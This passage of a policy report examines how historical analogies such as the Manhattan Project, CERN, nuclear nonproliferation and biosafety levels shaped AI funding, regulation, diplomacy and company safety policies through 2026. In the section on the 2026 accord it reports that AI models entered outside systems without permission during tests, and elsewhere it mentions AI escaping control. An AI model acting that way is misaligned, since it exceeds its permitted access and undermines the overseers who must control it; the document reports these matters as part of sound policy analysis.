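The order requires the energy secretary to combine the government's supercomputers, scientific data and AI models in one platform. It gave him 60 days to list at least 20 scientific problems, in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and critical materials, and 270 days to try to show the platform working on one of them. The order sets security rules, but they don't reflect Groves's wish to keep each scientist ignorant of the others' work. The department's annual report to the president must cover publications and student participation.

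The order does not mention AGI. It states seven times that work depends on the money Congress makes available, a restriction that an executive order can't remove. Its most specific use of history is to note that the Manhattan Project laid the basis for the Energy Department and its laboratories. That is a good reason to mention the project in an order addressed to the department, but it has little to do with how the mission works.

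The Genesis Mission's design is much like that of an earlier Energy Department proposal, and closer to it than to the Manhattan Project. In July 2024, four months before the commission reported, the department proposed FASST, an initiative that would have used its laboratories' data and supercomputers to build AI for science, energy and security. Two senators introduced a bill to give it $2.4 billion a year for five years, but Congress did not pass it. Department officials had wanted such a programme under a president who did not call it a Manhattan Project, so they probably had enough reason to want Genesis without the analogy.

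McKenzie (2025), in *Trump Administration Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Boost Science through AI*, reported that administration officials compared the scale of the Genesis Mission to that of both the Manhattan Project and Apollo. Those two projects differed greatly in secrecy, and people who cite them together are usually talking about size.

The comparison fits worst on size. Scientific American pointed out that the order had no defined budget and came after deep cuts to research grants. A critic quoted by the American Institute of Physics said the administration had also proposed a 7% cut to the Energy Department's Office of Science. In March 2026 the department invited teams to apply for $293 million. By October it had chosen 297 projects, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

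Officials also count much larger sums. Wilkinson (2026), in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, reports that about 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion and that companies have committed $2.5 billion. Much of the companies' share is computing time and access to models rather than cash, such as Google's $40 million in AI tokens and cloud credits. The agencies' figure includes money from the Defense Department, which said in July that it was on track to commit over $200 million in fiscal year 2026 and had plans for over $1.3 billion more.

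It is unclear how much of the agencies' money is new. An agency can commit funds to Genesis by relabeling existing research or by moving money from other work. Darío Gil, the Energy Department official who runs the mission, has disputed reports that his office is diverting research funds to it (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

Congress controls new funding, and the analogy has not made it generous. The White House requested $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office for fiscal year 2027, and both chambers rejected the request. A Senate committee's November 2026 draft would provide about $468 million for Genesis work across three offices. In early December, the department was still running on a temporary budget set to expire on the 11th. Gil told Wilkinson that a lack of funding was limiting the mission. He had already said in June that the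 mission needed its own law to survive changes of government, according to Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026).

Spending on the Manhattan Project peaked at 0.4% of the American economy. The same share would give Genesis roughly $125 billion a year, more than 250 times what the Senate committee proposed. Even if all the commitments from agencies and companies were new money for a single year, they would total about $7.5 billion, or 6% of the $125 billion.

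The comparison may have appealed to the president or made other agencies keener to join, but no private records are available to check. Agencies had reason to support one of the president's priorities anyway, and companies had an interest in pleasing the government and winning scientists as customers. The strongest case for the analogy is that it helped an old plan get a president's signature. There is much less evidence that it determined the plan's contents, and it has not led Congress to fund a crash programme.

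### Europe's "CERN for AI"

In Europe, scientists promoted the analogy before politicians did. In 2018 AI researchers founded a network called CLAIRE, now called CAIRNE, and campaigned for a large shared centre modelled on CERN. In July 2024 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, promised a European AI Research Council to pool resources, "similar to the approach taken with CERN", as Centre for Future Generations' *Why EU's AI development needs a CERN moment* records. The official name did not catch on, and von der Leyen herself called the council the CERN for AI, according to Friends of Europe's *A "watershed" moment*.

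Anna-Lena Rüland of University College London studied how this happened in a 2025 article for the journal Minerva, which treats the campaign as lobbying by organised scientists. *We need a CERN for AI*, a conference paper on the same work, examines how the scientists got their proposal onto the agenda of EU policymakers. *How to lobby for large international science projects*, her summary for other researchers, draws lessons in persuasion from the campaign.

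The campaign is good evidence that an analogy can help set an agenda. Scientists used the comparison for six years before von der Leyen adopted it, and her promise kept a specific feature of CERN, the pooling of resources across countries. Other motives could explain why she wanted to spend more on AI, since Europe was falling behind the United States and China, but they explain less well why she promised a research council on CERN's model. One successful campaign can't show how often such analogies work, though, and a proposal can reach the agenda without being funded.

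When funding came, the Commission applied the "CERN for AI" label to a different project. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, von der Leyen announced InvestAI, which aimed to raise €200 billion for AI, of which companies and investors had pledged €150 billion. The plan included €20 billion for up to five "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each, where companies as well as scientists could train large models. The Commission described this partnership as akin to a CERN for AI. An opinion article in Science|Business, *The European Commission is playing with words*, quotes von der Leyen's claim in Paris that she had "launched the idea of a CERN of AI" and argues that the EU's initiatives fall far short of what Europe needs.

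The gigafactories would let users share expensive equipment, which is the most modest meaning of "CERN for AI". Unlike CERN, they would be on several sites, rely heavily on private investors and serve commercial users. The plan for them also grew out of existing policy. The EU had been buying supercomputers jointly with its member states since 2018, and in early 2024, before von der Leyen made her promise, it had decided to open such machines to AI companies.

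The closest thing to the promised research council is RAISE, a "virtual institute" that coordinates researchers, data and computing power in existing institutions. The Commission launched it as a pilot in November 2025 with €107 million, about a tenth of what CERN's members pay every year. The Commission also planned to spend €600 million from its research programme on computing for scientists, and to double its yearly research spending on AI to more than €3 billion. These sums are substantial, but most of the money goes through the EU's usual grants, which the Commission could have increased without mentioning CERN.

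| | CERN | Gigafactories | RAISE pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A treaty between governments | EU law and contracts with companies | The EU's research programme |
| Place | One laboratory | Up to five data centres | No site of its own |
| Money | More than 1 billion Swiss francs a year | €20 billion planned, partly private | €107 million |
| Users | Scientists | Companies and scientists | Scientists |

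In December 2025 CAIRNE published a report on the institution it still wanted. *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence*, published by CESAER, an association of technical universities, describes that proposal as a centre under public control with its own treaty. The campaigners had to specify this because their slogan had asked only for a "CERN for AI", which the Commission could say it was already building.

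## Case histories of regulation and international agreements

Regulation is better documented than most spending decisions. Legislators publish drafts, amendments and votes, and governors explain their vetoes, so anyone can check whether a historical analogy affected the wording. Motives are harder to establish, because a company that opposes a rule usually has money at stake whatever it thinks about China or the Cold War.

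### California's SB 1047

In February 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest AI models. The final version covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. The state's attorney general could have sued a developer whose model caused a disaster.

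The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website, stopsb1047.com, that urged Californians to contact their assembly members. It warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI", according to Transformer. This warning used the race frame without a historical analogy, as technology executives had done for years when opposing other rules. In 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American work on facial recognition would put the country behind Chinese competitors. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) recounts that his notes for the hearing also warned that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. If an industry gives the same reason for opposing privacy rules, antitrust action and safety tests, that reason is probably not its main one for opposing any of them.

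California's legislators heard the warning and passed the bill anyway in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. His veto message does not mention China. He objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost, which would miss smaller dangerous ones and give the public a false sense of security. He also pointed out that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and he had already publicly worried about a "chilling effect" on the industry. Concern for local companies would have been enough to explain a veto without the warning. The bill's amendments show no sign of the race frame either. Wiener softened the enforcement provisions that August after Anthropic and other companies complained about liability.

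In September 2025 Newsom signed another of Wiener's bills, SB 53, which requires large AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Politicians were talking about a race with China far more by then than when he vetoed SB 1047 a year earlier, so if the race had been his main reason for the veto, SB 53 should have been harder to sign. The comparison is imperfect because SB 53 asked much less of companies, but the China argument probably had little influence on the veto, unless private letters or calls show otherwise.

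### The AI Action Plan

The race frame is much more prominent in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race* (July 2025). Its first line says that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI, and an opening statement by President Trump calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The plan tells agencies to remove rules that hold back AI and to consider a state's AI laws when deciding where to spend federal AI money.

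The administration had chosen this direction before it wrote the plan. Trump's order of January 2025 called for a plan to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", and the previous summer his party had promised to repeal President Biden's AI order. Companies then asked for many of the same things. Abiri quotes their comments from March 2025, in which OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" and both OpenAI and Google argued against a patchwork of state laws. Anthropic asked the government to remove procedural barriers to using AI, but also wanted it to test powerful models.

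The race frame also fits policies that contradict each other. Biden's officials used it to justify keeping advanced chips from China. Trump's adviser David Sacks used it to argue for selling American technology widely, so that "the world runs on the American technology stack". The Action Plan itself includes research on how AI models work and how to test them, which the administration could equally well present as a way to win. Knowing that a government believes it is in a race is therefore not enough to predict which of these policies it will choose. The frame probably helped the administration defend deregulation, but the administration's general dislike of regulation explains more of the plan's contents.

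The frame may have had more effect abroad. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the administration released the plan. She told Transformer that a Chinese participant had complained that its first line made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. One remark is not much evidence, but a phrase written for American voters could plausibly affect another country's rules in this way.

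### Is falling behind a safety risk?

Abiri, a law professor, calls the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race the "Regulation Sacrifice". Other critics question whether there is a race at all. Abiri assumes there is one and asks whether deregulation would help a country win it. He thinks the case for deregulation depends on three assumptions, all of them false:

1. **A lead will last.** Abiri points out that the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. A country that weakened its rules to gain a few months would soon lose the lead and still have the weaker rules.
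2. **Regulation slows companies down a lot.** He replies that clear rules reduce uncertainty about liability, which can itself hold back investment. He adds that environmental standards did not destroy the car industry and helped to create Tesla and BYD.
3. **Being ahead without rules makes a country safer.** He expects unregulated AI to help hostile states spread disinformation in the near term and to put biological weapons within reach of small groups later. In the long term, he fears that rival countries will rush to deploy AGI that nobody can control.

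His title adapts the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. In his version, each country drops its safeguards because it fears the other, and both end up more vulnerable.

The first argument is weaker than it looks, because test scores bunch together as models approach the maximum score, so a 2% gap can correspond to a larger difference in ability. A lead of a few months may also matter a great deal if AI is improving quickly. The comparison with cars is only partly convincing. Emissions standards created demand for electric cars, but requiring safety tests does not give customers an obvious reason to buy a different AI model.

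The best argument against stricter American AI rules is that falling behind China is itself a safety risk. American rules bind American companies, so stricter ones could let a less careful developer take the lead. The world's most capable AI would then have the weakest safeguards, and the United States would have less influence over any international standard. A comfortable lead also gives a developer time to stop and fix a problem without being overtaken. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made part of this argument to Congress in 2023, when he warned of grave dangers from AI but said that an American pause would only hand power to adversaries "who do not share our values". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September 2026 he said that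 "nothing else would matter" if China won (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*).

The strength of this argument depends on how long a particular rule would delay American companies. Suppose they lead by six months and a new rule requires two weeks of testing before each release. If developers can work on the next model during the tests, the lead falls once, to about five and a half months. If the tests stop all other work and companies release four models a year, they lose eight weeks a year, and the lead disappears in a little over three years. A one-year pause that only the United States observes would put it six months behind. Bessent's argument is therefore a serious objection to a long pause by one country, but a poor objection to a law like SB 1047 unless its requirements would have caused long delays.

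The argument also assumes that the main danger lies in who controls the most powerful AI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) name three dangers of racing in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*: a country that races might be overtaken, provoke a war, or build an AI that escapes everyone's control. Winning does not help with the last, since an uncontrollable American system would endanger Americans too. They also write that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, and they fear that American haste could change that.

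China regulates generative AI, contrary to the story of an unregulated rival. Its July 2023 measures dropped a draft requirement for companies to get a licence before releasing any model, and Abiri cites scholars who think competition with the United States encouraged such leniency. But the measures kept security assessments, a register of algorithms and a duty to uphold "core socialist values". American companies had no national equivalent of any of these. Much of the Chinese system is meant to control what people can read, so it does not show that Chinese developers take more care over dangerous capabilities.

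### Chip export controls and the nuclear precedent

American controls on the export of AI chips to China resemble nuclear nonproliferation, because both are meant to deny a rival the scarce physical ingredient of a dangerous technology. In March 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had created and Eric Schmidt chaired, recommended tighter controls on the machines that make advanced chips, to keep the United States at least two generations ahead of China in chipmaking. In September 2022 the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that a lead of a couple of generations was no longer enough and that the country needed as large a lead as possible. Three weeks later the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the machines and the most powerful chips.

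Some of these steps involved the same people. Transformer, citing a report by Wired, traces the work on the controls to a few officials who had overlapped at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and in the White House. One of them, Jason Matheny, had served on the commission and had earlier studied threats to human survival at Oxford. People with that background would have known the nuclear precedents well, but no published record shows that these officials used them to design the rules.

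Ordinary export law is enough to explain the design of the 2022 chip export rules, which the Commerce Department could have written by extending what it was already doing. From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies ran a committee, CoCom, that restricted sales of technology, including computers above a certain speed, to communist countries. A 2018 law required the government to control "emerging and foundational technologies". In 2020, officials stopped foreign factories that used American tools from making chips for the Chinese company Huawei, and the 2022 rules applied the same legal device much more widely.

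Nuclear weapons appear in this history as a possible use of computers. In 2015 the US Commerce Department blocked sales to several Chinese supercomputing centres because it believed they were helping with "nuclear explosive activities". It also cited weapons of mass destruction, along with military planning and surveillance, when it explained its 2022 chip export rules. Concern that chips could help design nuclear weapons does not imply that officials saw chips as analogous to uranium.

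The Non-Proliferation Treaty was also a bargain, whereas the 2022 rules offered China nothing in return for restraint. The closest thing to a bargain came in January 2025, when the departing Biden administration issued a rule that sorted countries into three groups and let buyers in the middle group get more chips if they met security conditions. But American officials had already sorted countries into tiers for computer exports in the 1990s. The Trump administration withdrew the Biden rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

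The later rules look even less like nonproliferation. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider applications to sell China chips as powerful as Nvidia's H200 case by case, instead of refusing them by default. No government has a policy of considering sales of weapons-grade uranium to a rival in this way. A rule that took effect in November 2026 tightened the controls again, by requiring licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster describes. This closed a loophole that had let Chinese companies rent access abroad to chips they could not import.

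The nuclear comparison seems to have influenced proposals made after the chip export controls more than the controls themselves. Belfield's plan to tie chip imports to international checks is modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but he presents it as an extension of existing export controls. The controls made a nuclear-style treaty easier to imagine, whereas the analogy's supporters might expect the analogy to have led to the controls.

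### Two lessons from the internet

Two comparisons with the internet support opposite policies on AI. People who want light regulation point to the 1990s, when Congress mostly left the internet alone and American companies came to dominate it. People who want early regulation point to social media, which governments began trying to restrain only after it had billions of users. Both sides largely agree that light regulation helped the companies grow quickly, but they disagree about whether to judge the result by the industry's success or the harm to its users.

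The comparison with the 1990s came up in the debate over state AI laws. On 22 May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most of their AI regulations for ten years. Supporters warned that the country would otherwise lose the race with China. The obvious model was the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which temporarily stopped states from taxing internet access. Thierer (2025), a researcher at the R Street Institute, cited that act in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"* as an example of Congress keeping states from fragmenting a new market. He argued that Congress had let digital technology be "born free" and asked it to do the same for AI.

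Thierer did not sponsor the moratorium, and he gave this testimony in September 2025, after it had failed. But he had published a proposal for a "learning period" without state AI rules in May 2024, a year before the House voted. Ted Cruz, who led the effort in the Senate, also cited the 1990s as a model, though not the tax act specifically. At a hearing two weeks before the House vote, he announced a bill that would follow the approach Congress and President Clinton took "at the dawn of the internet" and prevent needless state regulation. The version he introduced in September 2025 let AI companies apply for waivers from federal rules but did not override state laws.

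The texts of the two moratoriums have less in common than their purpose suggests.

| | Internet Tax Freedom Act (1998) | House moratorium (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| What states could not do | Tax internet access, or single out online sales for extra tax | Enforce laws that restrict or regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decisions |
| Length | Three years at first; Congress kept extending it and made it permanent in 2016 | Ten years |
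| State rules already in force | States that already taxed internet access could continue | States would have had to stop enforcing them |
| What states could still do | Collect ordinary taxes that treated online and other sales alike | Enforce general laws that treated AI like other technology, and laws that made AI easier to use |
| Follow-up | A commission to study the question and report to Congress | None |
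| Outcome | Became law | Passed the House, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |

The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 and the proposed moratorium on state AI laws use almost the same words to impose a temporary ban on "any State or political subdivision", but Congress routinely uses that wording to override state law. The 1998 act was narrower and shorter, spared existing taxes and sent the question to a commission. The AI moratorium kept the idea of a temporary ban but dropped those limits. The name "learning period" comes from commercial spaceflight, where Congress has used it since 2004 for a ban on most federal safety rules for passengers.

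The moratorium's supporters had other motives too. Companies wanted one set of rules instead of fifty, and so did some Democratic governors. Thierer quotes Jared Polis of Colorado and Ned Lamont of Connecticut on the trouble a patchwork of state laws could cause. The internet comparison therefore seems to have given the industry a model for a policy it already wanted, and perhaps made that policy more respectable. It did not persuade the Senate, where 99 senators voted to remove the moratorium, including Ron Wyden, who had sponsored the tax act there in 1998. In December 2025 Trump instead ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

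The history is also less one-sided than the phrase "born free" suggests. In 1998, Congress passed a large spending law that included both the Internet Tax Freedom Act, which shielded the internet from certain state taxes, and the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, which set national limits on how websites collect data from children under 13.

Speeches about AI often draw a comparison with social media. "Congress failed to meet the moment on social media," Senator Richard Blumenthal said when he opened the first Senate hearing with Sam Altman in May 2023. Enacted AI laws that clearly rest on that regret are harder to find. The closest example is a bill that Blumenthal and Josh Hawley introduced the following month. Section 230, a provision of a 1996 law, protects internet companies from most lawsuits over what their users post. The senators wanted to make clear that this protection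 does not extend to what the companies' generative AI produces. Hawley said that Congress must not repeat with AI the mistakes it had made with Section 230.

This is unusually good evidence that an analogy shaped a proposal, because the remedy deals with the provision the sponsors regretted. Hawley had other reasons, however. He had been trying to limit Section 230 since 2019, when he accused social media companies of political bias, and the AI bill continued that effort. In December 2023 he asked the Senate to pass the bill without a vote, and Cruz objected. Neither internet comparison has yet produced a national AI law.

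### From an IAEA for AI to a scientific panel

OpenAI's leaders proposed "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence on 22 May 2023. Three weeks later the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said he would favour an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, but added that only member states could create one. In July he told the Security Council that possible models included the IAEA, the International Civil Aviation Organization and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate research for governments.

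That October Guterres appointed an advisory body to study the options. Its final report, in September 2024, recommended a scientific panel and a regular discussion among governments. It did not recommend an agency with powers to inspect or enforce, though it said governments might need one if the risks became more serious. UN members agreed to the panel and the discussion that month, and the General Assembly set out the details in August 2025. The panel has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and publish a report every year. In February 2026 the assembly approved the members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against.

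Politics and law explain the choice of a panel over an inspectorate better than the merits of either model. A panel does not inspect data centres, so the countries with the most advanced AI give up almost nothing by accepting one. The General Assembly could create it with a resolution, whereas governments had to negotiate and ratify a treaty to found the IAEA. Governments also disagreed about how dangerous AI was, which a panel could help them resolve but which they would have had to settle before creating an inspectorate. The United States voted against a panel that can only write reports, so it was very unlikely to accept inspectors.

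France and Canada had already drawn the climate comparison in 2018, when they announced plans for an international panel on AI modelled on the IPCC. The project became the Global Partnership on AI two years later. The IPCC's influence is clearer in the rules of the UN panel, which require its reports to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", very close to the IPCC's description of its own work. The similar wording is good evidence of borrowing, but perhaps not directly from the IPCC, since the UN has used similar language for other scientific bodies.

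The new panel differs from the IPCC in ways that suit a faster-changing technology. Governments approve the summaries of the IPCC's main reports line by line, and each round of reports takes at least five years. The AI panel's experts report annually and do not need that approval. The panel's mandate excludes military AI, where many people who invoke the IAEA see the greatest danger.

Belfield suggested a slower route to an agency. He hoped that government institutes for testing AI would first share their methods, then agree on safeguards, and eventually monitor compliance and inspect data centres. He thought an IAEA for AI could take decades, as the nuclear system did. So far, the IAEA model has influenced officials' discussions more than the institutions they have built.

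### The accord, the ban and the talks of 2026

The main agreements of 2026 rarely mention a precedent. On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces most of the wording, and none of it refers to a historical case. Each company promises four layers of protection:

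1. Controls on what its models can do and how they behave, during training and after release.
2. An internal team to check that the controls work.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator to check them independently.
4. A committee of independent directors to oversee the rest.

Anyone who has worked in corporate finance would recognise this structure. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, a 2002 law strengthened the same arrangement for company accounts, with internal controls, an outside auditor and an independent audit committee of the board. Nobody needed to announce the borrowing, because large companies already work this way. The two arrangements are much more alike than the Genesis Mission and the Manhattan Project, the precedent Trump's order named. People who search only for famous precedents could easily miss the ones that shape a document most.

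Recent events also influenced the accord, which requires companies to make sure that their models do not hack or enter other systems in unintended ways. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, connects this requirement to incidents at three of the companies. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models entered outside systems without permission during tests, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar problems.

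Trump likened the accord to "a constitution" when he presented it and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", as Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The companies had already agreed on the contents, and a constitution is a strange model for a voluntary promise that no court can enforce. The signatories wrote that it might make sense to turn their commitments into law over time. Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

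In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed something far stricter that month, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain warning signs, pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal department to oversee the field, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). The closest American precedent is probably the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which banned private ownership of the material for bombs and put a new civilian commission in charge. But any ban needs an agency to enforce it, so the similarity is weak evidence that nuclear history influenced the bill.

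The talks between the United States and China show that the race frame only loosely constrains policy. Less than two weeks after Bessent said that nothing else would matter if China won, he met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, and proposed a system for warning each other about AI incidents. Around the same time, Trump wrote, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" He and President Xi Jinping met at the White House in late September. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that they reached no formal AI agreement, but the American account of the meeting announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents.

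Framing AI as a race may have limited how far the talks went. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In a speech covered by the same article, Bessent said the two countries also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The only history the article reports from the speech is a 1784 American voyage that took ginseng to China to trade for tea, silk and porcelain. After the presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

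An outside scholar pointed out the Cold War precedents for such measures. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) compares the dialogue and the channel with confidence-building measures, the voluntary steps by which the United States and the Soviet Union tried to avoid starting a war by accident. She stresses that the dialogue and the channel are not arms control, because they limit nobody's AI and include no verification. The AI channel has much the same purpose as a 1971 agreement in which the two superpowers promised to tell each other at once about any accidental or unexplained nuclear incident.

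The evidence is clearer for a more recent precedent, the November 2024 agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Lonergan thinks the Chinese account of the September 2026 meeting echoes that wording when it says that AI "must be kept under human control". Diplomats often reuse language that both sides have already accepted, and they could have done so here without thinking about the Cold War.

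The Cold War comparison still helps in judging whether the channel will work. Soviet and American leaders used their direct line during the Middle East war of 1967, when each wanted the other to know what its navy was doing. The United States and China have had a telephone link between their defence ministries since 2008. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, who declined.

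## Case histories of AI company behaviour

The clearest case of an AI company drawing on a historical precedent involves laboratory safety. In September 2023, Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of commitments for handling models that could cause a catastrophe. The policy centred on AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which the company "modeled loosely after" the US government's biosafety levels.

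### From biosafety levels to AI Safety Levels

American health agencies define four levels of precaution for laboratories that handle microbes. At level 1, scientists work on an open bench with microbes that rarely harm healthy adults. At level 2, they handle moderately dangerous ones, such as salmonella, and restrict who can enter. Level 3 is for microbes that can kill people who breathe them in, such as the tuberculosis bacterium, so the ventilation has to draw air from the corridors into the laboratory. At level 4, scientists who study viruses such as Ebola usually wear sealed suits with their own air supply. The right level depends on the work as well as the microbe. A laboratory can test blood for HIV at level 2, but should use level 3 precautions to grow the virus in large amounts.

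Anthropic kept the idea of grading dangers and matching precautions to each grade. ASL-1 covered harmless systems, such as a chess program. ASL-2 covered Claude 2, Anthropic's model at the time, which could give some information about biological weapons but not reliably enough to be useful. An ASL-3 model would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or show early signs of acting on its own. Before training one, Anthropic would have to protect the model's weights well enough that criminals were unlikely to steal them. Anthropic could release it only if experts tried hard to make it do harm and failed. The company promised to pause training or delay a release if its precautions fell behind.

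| | Biosafety levels | Anthropic's policy, 2023 | Anthropic's policy, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the levels describe | Precautions for work with microbes | Precautions, and loosely the models that need them | Precautions for existing models only |
| Higher levels | All four defined | ASL-4 and above left for later | No fixed list of precautions for future models |
| Who writes the standard | Government agencies | Anthropic | Anthropic |
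| Who checks | The laboratory's institution, and federal inspectors for the most dangerous microbes | Anthropic, with help from outside experts | Anthropic, and outside reviewers it selects |

Anthropic itself noted a difference between biosafety levels and its AI Safety Levels (ASLs). The most dangerous microbes already exist, but nobody had yet built a model that would need ASL-4, so the company said it was "building the airplane while flying it". It promised to define each level before training models at the level below.

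A more basic difference is that a biosafety laboratory protects the public by keeping the microbe inside, whereas an AI company wants millions of people to use its model, even though it can lock up the model's weights in a similar way. Anthropic therefore needed a second set of precautions for release, such as filters that block dangerous requests, and biosafety practice offered little guidance on those.

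The scheme also lacked an outside authority. The US government's biosafety manual is mostly advisory, but American laboratories that hold the most dangerous microbes must register with the government and admit inspectors. Anthropic wrote its own standard and could change it, which a laboratory can't do with biosafety level 3. On 14 May 2025 it dropped the requirement that ASL-3 security stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 protections. Anthropic argued, perhaps rightly, that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting round the safeguards, and that few employees would be able to steal a model.

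The public also depended on Anthropic to report its own lapses. In October 2024 the company disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

Biosafety clearly shaped the form of Anthropic's policy, which borrowed its name, numbered levels and cumulative precautions, but it probably explains the decision to adopt a policy less well. The company also credited a framework for tying further development to safety tests, which the researcher Paul Christiano and the testing group ARC Evals were developing. Three months after Anthropic, OpenAI published a similar policy that used grades from "low" to "critical" instead of numbered, biosafety-style levels.

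### What remains of the levels

In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its promise to define each safety level in advance, because dangerous abilities "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". For example, a model that is very good at hacking but poor at biology might need strict precautions only against hacking.

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still uses the levels, but mainly as names for the safeguards on existing models. Anthropic found fixed lists of precautions for future models "overly rigid". The policy now describes dangerous abilities and recommends that any developer whose model has one make a strong argument that the risk is under control.

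Anthropic also weakened its promise to pause. It reasoned that if one careful company stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. It now commits to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead, or if all its main competitors have strong safety measures and it has yet to match them. It says it may pause in other cases too. Delaying in the second case resembles the best strategy in the high-risk version of the hypothetical race described earlier, where each side should take care if the other does. Anthropic explained the change as a collective action problem and did not refer to a past arms race.

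Outside scrutiny of Anthropic has grown as its safety levels have become less prominent. The company now publishes regular reports on the risks from its models, and in some cases independent experts must review them. The reviewers can't have a financial interest in the company, and they can publish their criticisms. Anthropic selects the reviewers, but a trust that helps oversee the company must approve them.

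GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis of the rewrite, reports that 11 other companies have adopted similar frameworks since 2023 and that laws in California, New York and the European Union built on them. If so, the biosafety comparison may have had a large indirect effect. But most of those companies and legislators borrowed the idea of matching precautions to thresholds of danger, which can be understood without any knowledge of biosafety.

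### Holding back research

The usual precedent for secrecy among scientists is the physicist Leo Szilard's attempt to keep research on nuclear fission out of the journals. In February 1939, weeks after news of fission reached the United States, he wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris to suggest that physicists withhold results that might help Germany build a bomb. Szilard and some colleagues in America held back their own papers for a time, but the French team did not agree. It reported in March that fission releases neutrons, which a chain reaction needs, and estimated in April that each fission released about 3.5 of them. Two days after the April paper appeared, two scientists in Hamburg wrote to the German war ministry about the possibility of a nuclear explosive.

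Szilard had more success in 1940, when he persuaded Enrico Fermi to withhold a measurement of how graphite behaves in a reactor. Withholding it helped mislead the Germans. The same year, American physicists set up a committee that asked journals to delay sensitive papers. By then the war had begun, and scientists had much more reason to cooperate.

Katja Grace studied this history in 2015 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of advanced AI. In Hatz's summary, Grace found that Szilard had "limited or ambiguous success", though his efforts probably contributed to later censorship and made physicists more aware of how others might use their work. Hatz also reports a warning from Zaidi and Dafoe that secrecy can damage an organisation's deliberations and the trust that cooperation requires. In 2018 the institute began to keep most of its new research private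 by default. This policy is consistent with Szilard's example, but the institute was already worried about speeding up AI and could have adopted it without that example.

OpenAI followed a precedent from computer security when it held back the full version of GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text, in February 2019. It released only a small version and called this an "experiment in responsible disclosure". Under that practice, someone who finds a flaw in a program first tells its maker privately, often allows about 90 days for a repair, and then publishes. OpenAI also mentioned biotechnology as a field with long experience of such publication decisions. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

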